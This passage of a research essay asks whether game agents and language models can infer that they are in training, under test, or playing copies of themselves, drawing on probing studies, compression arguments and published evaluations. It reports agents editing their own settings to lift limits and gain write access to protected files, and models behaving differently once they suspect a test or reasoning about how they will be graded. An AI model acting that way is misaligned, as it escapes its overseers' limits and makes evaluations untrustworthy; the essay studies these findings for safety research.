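The post also raises the more basic doubt that living in a simulation may not be clearly different from living in a universe with laws. This doubt is weaker for an agent in training, because its weights change between games in ways that the rules of the game don't explain.

Beane and colleagues knew what to look for because physicists run simulations and know what errors a grid produces. A tic-tac-toe agent has never seen a simulation, and it has never seen a continuous space to compare with its nine squares.

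### Which claims the traces support

The table lists the strongest conclusion each trace could reasonably support, assuming the agent can notice the trace and think of the explanation. These judgments are original to this discussion.

| Trace | Claim it supports | Explanation without a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for winning only | None | Winning is part of the game |
| Detailed, corrected reward that the agent observes | A maker with a purpose, moderately | Something like pain and pleasure |
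| A reluctance that nothing in the world explains | Changes that follow from a score, and a maker, both weakly | A danger the agent hasn't discovered |
| An opponent that keeps pace | None beyond "I change" | The opponent is a copy, or a rival in an arms race |
| Physics that varies more as the agent improves | A bounded artifact and a maker, fairly strongly | An unknown law that links skill and physics |
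| Physics that varies regardless of skill | A bounded artifact, weakly | Something like weather |
| Flaws in the simulator | A bounded artifact, weakly | A law the agent hasn't worked out |
| Rules that make games fair and decisive | A maker with a purpose, weakly | Coincidence |

None of these traces points specifically to machine learning. Physics that changes with the agent's skill would suggest that something measures its performance, but a trainer who rewarded a living animal and made its tasks harder would leave the same evidence. To infer that it is a network whose weights a program adjusts, the agent would already need some idea of such a network.

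## Whether a game agent would form the concept of training

An agent can use evidence that it is in training only if it can represent that hypothesis. An agent that weighs evidence multiplies the odds of each hypothesis it is considering by a likelihood ratio, so evidence cannot raise its confidence in a hypothesis it has never thought of. Suppose the tic-tac-toe agent sees that openings that happen to win become more common afterward. If the only explanations it can form are that players' habits drift and that players have moods, it will divide its confidence between those two however long it watches.

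An optimist would expect a game agent that reasons well enough to need surprisingly little data to form the hypothesis that it is in training. A skeptic would reply that training doesn't tend to produce this hypothesis, because knowing about training doesn't help the agent win games.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer

The best-known statement of the optimist's case is a short story. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars start to flicker, one per second, and after a month and a half they have transmitted about four million bits, which form a picture. Two more pictures arrive, ten and twenty years later. Physicists work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space, and after one major revision their theory predicts the later pictures almost perfectly. Eventually they become reasonably certain that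 their universe is a simulation running on a computer in that other space.

A game agent would have to make much the same inference. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his observations. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

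Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of observation can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But twenty bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, so a single game can carry almost 18 bits, and a thousand games could in principle pick one hypothesis out of 2¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. The hypotheses also needn't come from the data. Riemann worked out his geometry before Einstein needed it, and an agent that explored mathematics might likewise come across rules with adjustable numbers before suspecting that it was such a rule itself.

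In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, an online discussion of the claim, one participant argues that if narrow systems can already do simple science orders of magnitude better than people, we should raise our estimate of what a superintelligence could do with a falling apple.

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that the first few frames rule out a great many possible worlds, but frame 21 adds little to the first 20. Many theories also fit what the webcam shows. Two apples fall side by side without visibly moving toward each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. Cavendish needed a purpose-built apparatus to measure that attraction, with a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out the wind. titotal illustrates the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are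 computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

A game agent's data has similar defects. Once the agent plays tic-tac-toe well, nearly every game is a draw along familiar lines, and another thousand games add little information. It can't build an apparatus because it can only fill squares. Yudkowsky's story is about what people with a rich stock of concepts could do with a little data. His physicists knew about computers and simulations before the first star flickered, so they already had the idea they needed. A game agent starts without such a stock of concepts.

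### What training tends to build

The skeptic starts from the way a network gets its concepts. Training moves the weights in whatever direction improves a score, so it should build the representations that help with the score and no others. Silver and colleagues give the quantity that AlphaGo Zero's training program tried to make as small as possible:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²

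In the first term, *z* is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and *v* is the network's forecast of it. The middle term compares *p*ₐ, the probability the network assigns to each move, with *π*ₐ, the probability assigned to that move by a search through possible continuations. The last term is the sum of all the squared weights, multiplied by *c* = 0.0001.

Suppose that a thousand of the weights, each of size 0.1, came to represent the thought "a program is adjusting me". Neither the winner of a game of Go nor the best move depends on whether this is true. The thought would therefore leave the first two terms unchanged and add 0.001 to the third. That increase is small, but nothing offsets it, so training would tend to shrink those weights toward zero.

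The order in which AlphaGo Zero learned things is consistent with this. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are sequences of captures that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero surprised its makers by understanding ladders only much later in training. It learned concepts in the order in which they improved its score, rather than in order of how easy people find them.

The optimist can reply that people hold many beliefs that never helped their ancestors survive or reproduce, such as beliefs about quantum mechanics. Evolution favored a general ability to reason, and people later applied it to questions that had never affected survival or reproduction. If a game rewarded general reasoning, an agent could likewise form beliefs that the game never rewarded.

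This reply is sound, but whether it applies depends on the game. Go evidently did not require general reasoning. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and its network received only the positions of the stones and whose turn it was. A search program written by its designers also did much of the look-ahead outside the network. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of the time, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The search considers only moves on a Go board, so more search time would improve AlphaGo Zero's play without extending its reasoning beyond Go.

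An agent "as capable as we like" could therefore mean either one that plays its game perfectly or a general reasoner that has experienced only a game. Perfect play alone would not challenge the skeptic's view. The optimist's argument requires a general reasoner, and it is unclear whether any game as simple as Go would produce one.

The skeptic's argument also has an exception in games where the best move depends on the stage of training, as it did for the StarCraft agents that received the iteration number as an input. In such games, training would favor at least a rough sense of how far it has progressed.

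### The shortest description of a training run

Suppose the general reasoner exists and remembers every game. The following argument, which is original to this discussion, suggests that the training hypothesis would then have a very large advantage over its rivals.

The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out the odd result that, by this measure, AlphaZero's large, superhuman network contains hardly any information. This is because the rules of the game and the training algorithm are both simple to describe, and AlphaZero used no human data.

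The same fact could help an agent that is trying to explain its past. A complete history of self-play has a short description, or recipe: the rules of the game, the design of the network, the update rule, and the random seed, which is the number that determines all the program's random choices. Silver and colleagues published enough figures to roughly compare the recipe with other ways of describing the history.

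| | Three-day run | Forty-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| Saved versions, one per 1,000 steps | 700 | 3,100 |
| Weights, calculated from the layer sizes | 23 million | 46 million |
| Bits to list every saved version | 500 billion | 5 trillion |
| Bits to list every move | 8 billion | 50 billion |
| Bits for the recipe (a guess) | 1 million | 1 million |

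The figures for listing the versions assume 32 bits per weight. A reasoner that saw only the games could list the moves instead of the weights. With 362 options per move, counting a pass, each move takes about 8.5 bits, so a game of 200 moves takes about 1,700 bits. The million bits for the recipe is a guess, equal to about 125 kilobytes of compressed program, which is probably more than the recipe needs.

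By these figures, the recipe for the three-day run is about 8,000 times shorter than the list of moves and 500,000 times shorter than the list of policies. Solomonoff induction, the idealized method of prediction that Byrnes and Shah discussed, roughly halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each bit needed to state it. Given the whole history, a reasoner using this method would overwhelmingly favor a hypothesis that contained the training algorithm.

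A game agent would need many games to form the concept of training. One game takes 1,700 bits to list, so a million-bit recipe becomes shorter than the list only after about 600 games. Even then, the shortest program would leave out the update rule until the play began to change. AlphaGo Zero's weights stayed fixed within each batch of games, so the first batch all came from the same untrained network. A program could reproduce that batch with just the network and the search, and adding the update rule would only make it longer.

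Real hardware makes the recipe longer. The training ran on 64 graphics processors while other machines played the games and tested new versions, and none of them waited for the others. Small variations in timing would have affected which games went into which training step, so a rerun with the same seed would probably have gone differently. A description of what actually happened has to list either those variations or the moves that the recipe fails to predict.

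In the worst case, the seed becomes useless and the recipe only helps predict how the players' habits will change. If that saved 0.01 bits per move, an invented figure, it would save 2 bits per game, and the recipe would need 500,000 games instead of 600 to save as many bits as it takes to state. It would still save more than that over the whole run, but a vaguer hypothesis might do better. "Moves that win become more common" could take a few hundred bits to state and might provide much of the same saving, so it would save that many bits within a few hundred games once the play had started to change. A reasoner that settled on this hypothesis would have the second of the five claims, that its changes follow from its score, but not the fifth, that the method is machine learning.

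No real agent could find the exact recipe by searching. Finzi and colleagues note that the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks truly random to any observer who lacks the seed and has realistic computing power. Suppose an agent knew everything in the recipe except a 64-bit seed, and could reject each wrong seed after generating one move. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds per move, and at that speed, trying every seed on one machine would take more than 200 billion years.

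Finzi and colleagues also show why an observer with limited computing power might learn something other than the shortest description. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict the grid by running the rules. A limited observer does better by learning which shapes emerge and how they move. An agent in self-play might similarly learn how styles of play rise and fall without ever looking for the update rule that produces them.

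Finding the algorithm would also not be enough for the agent to believe "it is training me". The algorithm generates both players' moves in every game without marking any as the agent's own. Byrnes had this gap in mind in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* when he denied that third-person facts could yield a first-person view. An agent that is playing has a first-person belief to start from, and it takes only about 23 more bits to specify which of 4.9 million games it is in and which side it is playing. But the agent must still recognize the rule that the algorithm keeps adjusting as the rule it is using now.

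The recipe describes how the weights change, but not who ran the program or why. An agent that inferred the recipe through compression might therefore take the update rule for a law of nature. Other evidence, such as physics that varies with the agent's skill, could lead it to infer a designer without learning how the designer trains it.

### Concepts inside trained networks

Researchers can test which concepts a game-playing network has formed, usually with a linear probe. This is a very simple model that predicts some fact, such as whether a queen is in danger, from the network's internal activity. If the probe predicts accurately on positions it was not trained on, the activity contains that fact in an easily accessible form. Researchers keep the probe simple so that it can't compute the fact itself.

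*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* probed the network for well over a hundred human chess concepts, at every layer and at many points in a training run of a million steps. The researchers scored probes for numerical concepts by *r*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for always predicting the average. One target was Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which that chess program calculated using rules its developers wrote by hand. The probes scored very low on this target early in training, started to improve substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers by 64,000. As controls, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board and also had it predict random numbers.

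AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it must have formed these concepts because they help in chess. Early in training, its evaluations depended mainly on which side had more material, and king safety and mobility became important much later. The network also represented whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so it was looking at least one move ahead from the other player's side. The researchers caution that a probe finds only a correlation, so the network might be using some other quantity that usually accompanies the human concept.

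Some of AlphaZero's concepts were new to people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in the network's activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that they could teach to another network and that human games did not already contain. Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles. Their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. The published version (Schut, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) describes all four as current or former world champions and calls the study preliminary. With only four players, practice or luck could account for part of the gain.

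Self-play can therefore produce concepts that nobody supplied, including some that world champions lack. This is evidence against the claim that a network can acquire only the ideas its makers give it. But all of these concepts are about chess positions and help to win chess games, as the skeptic would expect.

The concept of training is partly about players, and networks can represent facts about players too. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in text records of 16 million human chess games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% of the time on a model of the same size with random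 weights.

Karvonen also tested whether the larger model used this information. In normal games, adding a "high skill" pattern to the model's activity raised its win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish only from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting the pattern cut it to 11.9%. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the pattern raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The random moves may have led the model to predict the moves of weak players, and the added pattern may have corrected this.

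Representing skill helped Karvonen's model predict the next move, because the players in its data varied in skill and this affected how they played. In pure self-play, both players are always equally good, so representing skill wouldn't improve a prediction made from the position alone. An agent that plays against snapshots from many stages of training is closer to Karvonen's model, and might well come to represent its opponent's strength.

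Karvonen's probes also sorted the pieces into "mine" and "yours" instead of white and black, following an earlier finding about a network trained on the board game Othello. These labels don't necessarily indicate a concept of self. "Mine" means the side about to move, and because the chess models predict both sides' moves, it switches between white and black every turn.

The best evidence on when an agent forms a representation of another player comes from a cooperative game. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents to make soup in a simulated kitchen. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do. The agent was rewarded only for soup, and its design had no component specifically for modeling others.

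After training, the researchers paired the agent with 46 partners in five kitchens and probed its memory for the partners' speeds. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random data, but they improved as the agent saw more of its partner. They worked best for agents that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs, and much worse for agents that had met equally varied partners but couldn't assign the jobs.

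Mon-Williams and colleagues also mention an earlier design in which an agent uses its own policy to infer what others are trying to do, which is an engineered form of projection. They cite other work that found signs of planning in recurrent agents that had learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues the research on planning in chess networks.

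The kitchen result supports the skeptic on the main point, since the representation was clearest where it could affect the agent's actions. It also implies that, to produce knowledge of training, a game would need to offer choices whose payoffs depend on training. Ordinary self-play offers few such choices, because a single game has almost no effect on what the training program does next.

### A probe for the stage of training

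The AlphaZero researchers probed many versions of the network but did not test whether it represented its stage of training. Each concept they probed for was a function of the chess position, so its value for a given position was the same at step 1,000 as at step 1,000,000. Schut and colleagues did compare two versions of AlphaZero, but their purpose was to choose suitable chess positions. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one about a 61% chance of winning.

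Foerster and colleagues found traces of training in their StarCraft agents' memory, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found them in a language model. These traces come closer to a concept of training, but neither result shows that a game agent represents how far its own training has progressed.

Probing a network directly for a concept of training is difficult. The stage of training is constant within a single saved version, so a probe has no variation to learn from. Between versions all the weights differ, and a probe might work out each version's stage from those differences alone, even if the network doesn't represent it.

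The following design, which is original to this discussion, is meant to avoid this problem. A self-play agent remembers many games and has a reason to care about the stage of training. Before each game, it forecasts how often its opponent will open in the center a thousand games later, and it earns a small reward if it is right. A good forecast allows for large changes in the opponent's play early in training and small ones late in training.

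Researchers could repeat the training several times from the same starting weights, with different random choices, and save a hundred versions of the agent from each run. They could then show every version the same set of recorded games and record its activity. Using some of the runs, they could train a linear probe to predict from this activity how many games a version has trained on, and then test the probe on the other runs.

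The most important control separates the stage of training from skill by training another agent with smaller weight updates, so that it takes 300,000 games to become as strong as the original agents were after 100,000. At that point, the probe should output about 300,000 for this agent if it tracks the stage of training, or about 100,000 if it tracks skill.

A further control would assign rewards at random in one run, so that the weights keep changing but the agent never improves. If a probe dates versions of this agent as accurately as it dates versions from normal training, it is probably measuring how far the weights have drifted. It would also help to include agents that receive the number of games played so far as an input. If the probe can't detect the stage of training even in these agents, it is too weak for a negative result in others to be informative.

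Passing these controls would still only show a correlation, so the last step is to intervene, as Karvonen did. Researchers would shift the agent's activity toward the pattern for "early in training". If the agent then plays worse, the pattern probably stands for skill. If it plays as well as before but forecasts larger changes in its opponent, it is using something like a sense of how far a process has progressed, though it need not have any idea what the process is leading to.

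Researchers should then repeat the whole procedure without the forecasting task. The optimist would expect a capable enough agent to keep track of the stage of training anyway, and the skeptic would expect its representation of that stage to disappear.

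## Language models, whose training text describes them

A language model starts with the concept that the tic-tac-toe agent would find hardest to form, that of an AI in training. Before developers turn it into an assistant, it has already processed many explanations of neural networks, training and reward, but it has no particular reason to apply them to itself. It has a theory of its situation before it has a concept of itself, whereas a game agent would have to start from a concept of itself and work towards the theory.

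### Concepts from the training text

Most of a language model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. If the model gives the actual next token a probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*. Suppose the text so far is "after each batch, the optimizer adjusts the" and the next word is "weights". A model that gives "weights" a probability of 1% gets a penalty of 4.6, and one that gives it 50% gets 0.7.

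The skeptic's argument about Go supports the opposite conclusion for language models. Knowing that programs adjust networks is useless in Go, but it helps predict much of what people write, so training on their text favors that knowledge. The further thought "and I am such a network" helps much less, because the next word depends on who wrote the sentence, usually a person.

A pretrained model therefore has no fixed "I". It continues a sailor's letter as the sailor and a conversation with an AI as the AI. OracleBot, the invented system from the taxonomy of self-awareness, is in much the same position. The training text is also older than the model, so it describes earlier systems in detail but contains only speculation about this one.

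### How the description attaches to the assistant

Developers next train the model on conversations. They usually have it imitate example answers, then reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly. In many of the examples, the assistant calls itself an AI and gives its name and its maker's. After this training, the model associates the "I" in the assistant's answers with "AI model", much as it associates the "I" in the sailor's letter with ships.

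In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues showed that a model's behavior can depend on such a label. They trained language models on short documents about invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. Then they gave a model a question in English and a prompt that cast it as Pangolin. The prompt did not mention German, and the model had seen no examples of Pangolin's answers, but it could still reply in German. This worked only if the training documents stated each fact in many different ways, and larger models did better.

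An assistant can pick up a lot about itself from its name alone, and some of it may be false. In late 2024, DeepSeek's V3 often introduced itself as ChatGPT, probably because its training text contained so many of ChatGPT's answers.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) measures this kind of self-knowledge with more than 13,000 questions. All 16 models tested scored above chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models with assistant training did better on these questions than the pretrained models they came from, but not on tests of general knowledge. One would expect this if pretraining supplies the facts and later training teaches the model to apply them to itself.

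### Told or inferred?

When an assistant writes "I am an AI", it may only be repeating what its developers trained it to write. Similarly, a child whose parents tell her that she is adopted has a true belief about herself that she didn't work out on her own.

An experiment proposed here for the first time could help separate the two. Developers would train a pretrained model as an assistant on conversations that never mention what the assistant is. If the model still called itself an AI, that would not settle the question, because the web contains many polite, thorough answers from AI assistants and the model might just be continuing text that resembles them. So the developers would train a second model from the same starting point, on conversations in which the assistant is Anna, a librarian who answers letters.

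They would then give the model more and more evidence that it is not Anna. Time stamps might show that she summarized a 300-page report two seconds after receiving it, or that she answered letters in forty languages in one afternoon. A model that reasons about itself should increasingly doubt that it is Anna as the evidence gets stronger, while one that only repeats its training would keep answering as her.

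In a control version, the same time stamps would belong to Anna's colleague Ben. If the model concluded that Ben must be a machine but never doubted that Anna was human, it would understand the evidence without applying it to itself. A model could also realize the story was false but stay in character, so the developers would have to reward true answers or probe the model's internal activity. A more radical version of the test would pretrain the model only on text from before AI existed.

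The closest published evidence of inference comes from a narrower case. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models on risky economic decisions, using data that never described the behavior as risky. The models then described it accurately. They reported an effect of training that nobody had told them about, which the tic-tac-toe agent could not do from its weights. But they had learned the concept of risk from text, and a model can know that it takes risks without knowing that training is the reason.

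Developers almost certainly tell today's assistants that they are AI, but can't tell them in advance what situation they will be in at a given moment. That information has to come from the prompt.

### Clues about the present situation

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on this. Each worked as an agent on a simulated Linux computer that also held the agent's own source code and settings. In one of the eleven tasks, a setting cut the agent's output short, so it could not finish a long answer. Nobody told the agent about the setting, so it had to realize that the problem was in itself rather than in the task, much as Perry had to stop looking down the aisle and check his own cart. Then it had to find the file containing the setting and change the limit. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded,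 in about 1% of its attempts.

A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 20% of attempts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, passed three. It turned a disabled database tool back on (70% of attempts), found one of its own earlier answers in the log files (34%) and gave itself permission to write to a protected file (78%). Every model failed every attempt at four of the tasks. The agents succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant settings, so they could do the work but usually failed to look at their own setup.

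Phuong and colleagues expected models to improve at this soon. The models they tested are now several generations old, and the most recent measurements cover a different inference, whether a model notices that it is being tested.

### Noticing a test

Testers usually make an evaluation look like an ordinary job, so a model has to infer that it is being tested. It can do this because it knows what jobs and tests tend to look like, and can therefore estimate how likely a given message is in each, which the tic-tac-toe agent could not do. Suppose a message mentions, within a few lines, that the company will replace the assistant tomorrow and that the assistant has its manager's password. If this combination appeared in 1 of 100 tests and 1 of 100,000 real jobs (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio would be 1,000. Even if only 1 in 100 of the model's tasks were a test, the message would raise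 the odds of a test from 1 to 99 to about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

Nolan (October 2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. The finding came from the model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes with a model.

The figures since then have both fallen and risen. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, found written signs of this awareness in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade outlet Forkast. For GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast gives 41.1%. A model can notice a test without writing that it has, so the drop to 16% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol noticed fewer tests.

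A main finding of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so. He thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be aware of them unless OpenAI changes its approach.

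Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model does not voice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator reviews each transcript of a safety audit with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the idea of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card's wording leaves unclear how common this awareness is, and that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how it changed the model's behavior.

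*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one such estimate from a small experiment. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. With one added line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The experiment also measures how a model behaves after being told about a test, which is easier than noticing the test itself.

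Being tested differs from being trained, because a test normally doesn't change the model's weights. Closer to knowing that one is in training is what OpenAI calls metagaming, a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it is working in. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player may choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" when a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. Such a model has the idea that its work will be scored from outside the task, but not necessarily that the score will be used to change its weights.

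This kind of reasoning became more common during part of o3's training, when OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to build the model's capabilities, before any safety training. The skeptic about game agents could have predicted this, because a model in this setting can score higher by working out what the grader checks, just as thinking about one's partner helped in the simulated kitchen.

### Recognizing its own writing

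An assistant can thus know that it is an AI and who made it, and it can often know that somebody is testing it. It cannot determine from these facts whether another player runs on the same weights.

What counts as a copy is also less clear for language models. Once training ends, the tic-tac-toe agent's policy depends only on its weights, but an assistant's policy also depends on its prompt. Two assistants with the same weights can therefore behave very differently if only one is instructed to be selfish.

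One way to recognize a copy would be by its writing, and in principle this doesn't take much text. Let *p* be the probability that one model gives to each token of a text, and *q* the probability that another model gives to it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two possible authors is

log LR = Σ log(*p*/*q*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If the first model wrote the text, the sum grows on average by some amount *D* per token, which measures how much the two models differ. If *D* is only 0.01, then 500 tokens add up to 5, and the likelihood ratio is *e*⁵, or about 148 to 1 for the true author. But the calculation requires both models' probabilities. A model that reads a text has at most its own, and it may not be able to report even those.

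Early results conflicted. According to Long and Teplica, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could, without special training, distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues had models answer security questions and later pick out their own answers from a set. The models showed no consistent ability to do this and seemed to choose the best answer, regardless of its source.

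*Know Thyself?* (Bai et al., 2025), a later study, tested ten models and found little evidence that they recognize their own text. Only four ever named themselves as the author of a text, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models tended to credit text to the GPT and Claude families, which looks more like guessing a famous name than recognition.

In a related test, Anthropic measured whether Claude models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favoritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 favored such transcripts by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Because the testers name the author, the test shows how a model treats its own work, but not whether the model could have recognized that work.

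### Playing against one's own name

Long and Teplica studied what happens when somebody supplies an opponent's identity in a game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and put some of them into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it evenly. If a player contributes *C* and the two contributions add up to *T*, the player earns

(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2

A player gets back 0.8 points for each point it contributes, so a player who cares only about its own score should contribute nothing. If both players contribute nothing, each earns 10 points per round, whereas each would earn 16 if both contributed all 10. A player who was certain that its opponent would make exactly the same choice could expect 1.6 points back for each point it contributed, so it should contribute all 10. This is the superrational argument for cooperation again, so believing "that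 is me" about the opponent could change how much a player contributes.

In Study 1, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Each model had instructions to put the common good first ("collective"), to maximize its own payoff ("selfish"), or neither ("neutral"). Each pair played 100 games of each of the nine combinations under two descriptions of the opponent. One was "another AI agent". The other was the model's own name, so GPT-4o was told it was playing GPT-4o when it was still playing Sonnet 4.

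The table shows how the average contribution per round changed when the prompt gave the model's own name, in games where both players had the same kind of instructions. Study 2 repeated the experiment with different wording.

| Model | Collective, Study 1 | Collective, Study 2 | Neutral, Study 1 | Neutral, Study 2 | Selfish, Study 1 | Selfish, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +0.51 | +0.30 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
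| Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +0.47 | +0.18 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.35 | +0.19 | −0.17 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −0.40 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

By these figures, the name made collective players less generous in Study 1 and selfish players more generous. Long and Teplica reach the same conclusion for every model except Llama 4, which followed no clear pattern across the nine combinations. But in one sentence of their results, they report that all four models contributed less when both players were selfish. This contradicts their table and summary, so it is probably a slip.

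The rise in contributions among selfish players may be due to a missing instruction. The paper prints two versions of the selfish prompt that includes the model's name. The version in the main text includes the instruction to maximize one's own payoff, and the version in the appendix leaves it out. If the experiment used the appendix version, these players had no selfish instruction, and they may have contributed more for that reason alone. In Study 2, where the printed prompts include the instruction, the rise nearly vanished or reversed. The paper's published code should show which version the models received.

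Llama 4 contributed more under its own name whenever Qwen3 was told to be selfish, and less whenever Qwen3 was told to be collective, regardless of Llama 4's own instructions. Qwen3 shifted in the same direction each time. Both models saw the total after every round, so one may have followed the other. The first round is better evidence of the name's effect, because neither model had seen the other play. In that round, the name already shifted contributions by 2 to 3 points for every model except Llama 4.

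In Study 2, the researchers reworded the prompts, no longer asked for reasoning, and stopped reminding the models each round of the rules and the opponent. The largest shift in any combination fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. Because they made these changes together, the results don't show which one mattered. The text and the table disagree here as well. According to the text, Sonnet 4 contributes less under its own name in every combination except neutral–neutral, and a selfish Qwen3 contributes more. In the table, when both players are selfish, Sonnet 4 contributes more under its own name and Qwen3 contributes less.

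In Study 3, the models played against actual copies of themselves, with four copies of one model, all given the same instructions, playing 50 games under each description. Among collective players, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when the prompt named the model, Llama 4 contributed up to 1.5 more, and Qwen3 contributed more for the first five rounds. Among selfish players, Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Seven of the twelve comparisons were significant. Naming the model had made collective players contribute less in Study 1, so the direction of the effect depends on the setup.

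However, Study 3 changed only the description of the opponent, which was always a copy, so it doesn't test recognition. To test that, researchers would describe every opponent as "another AI agent" and compare games against copies with games against other models.

It is also doubtful that the name produced the belief "that is me". The word "yourself" never appears in the prompts, so a model has to know its own name and infer that the opponent is itself. Some of the full prompts in Study 1 include the model's name but also refer to the opponent as "one other AI agent". In one explanation, Sonnet 4 noted that it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4" and went on, "this suggests I'm playing against another AI". Like Perry in front of the mirror, it picked out the right individual but took it for somebody else.

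The models seldom commented on playing against themselves. Some mentioned an opponent with similar reasoning abilities, and Long and Teplica suspect that this explains the effect. A model could respond to similar abilities without recognizing that the opponent is a copy.

### Guessing games against "AI models like you"

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others work that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and so on down to 0.

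Kim had 28 models play 50 times against each of three described opponents: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you", for a total of 4,200 trials. Kim counts a model as self-aware if it guesses reliably lower against AI models than against humans and doesn't guess higher when the AI models are "like you". By this standard, 21 of the 28 were self-aware. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI.

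This standard measures a belief about opponents. A human economist might also guess lower against computers than against the public, without believing herself to be a computer. The comparison between other AI models and "AI models like you" has more to do with the self. Its median difference was zero and its average difference was 1.15 points, though the difference went in the same direction for 20 of the 21 models. Kim acknowledges that twelve of the models had already reached a median of 0 and could hardly go lower, that a single game may not generalize, and that the results may depend on the wording. The wording also identifies the model as an AI.

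If all the players are exact copies and arrive at the same number, they tie whatever the number is, so recognizing copies gives a player no reason to guess 0. A model that guesses 0 against "AI models like you" is treating them as very good reasoners who might still choose a different number than it does.

### Game agents built on language models

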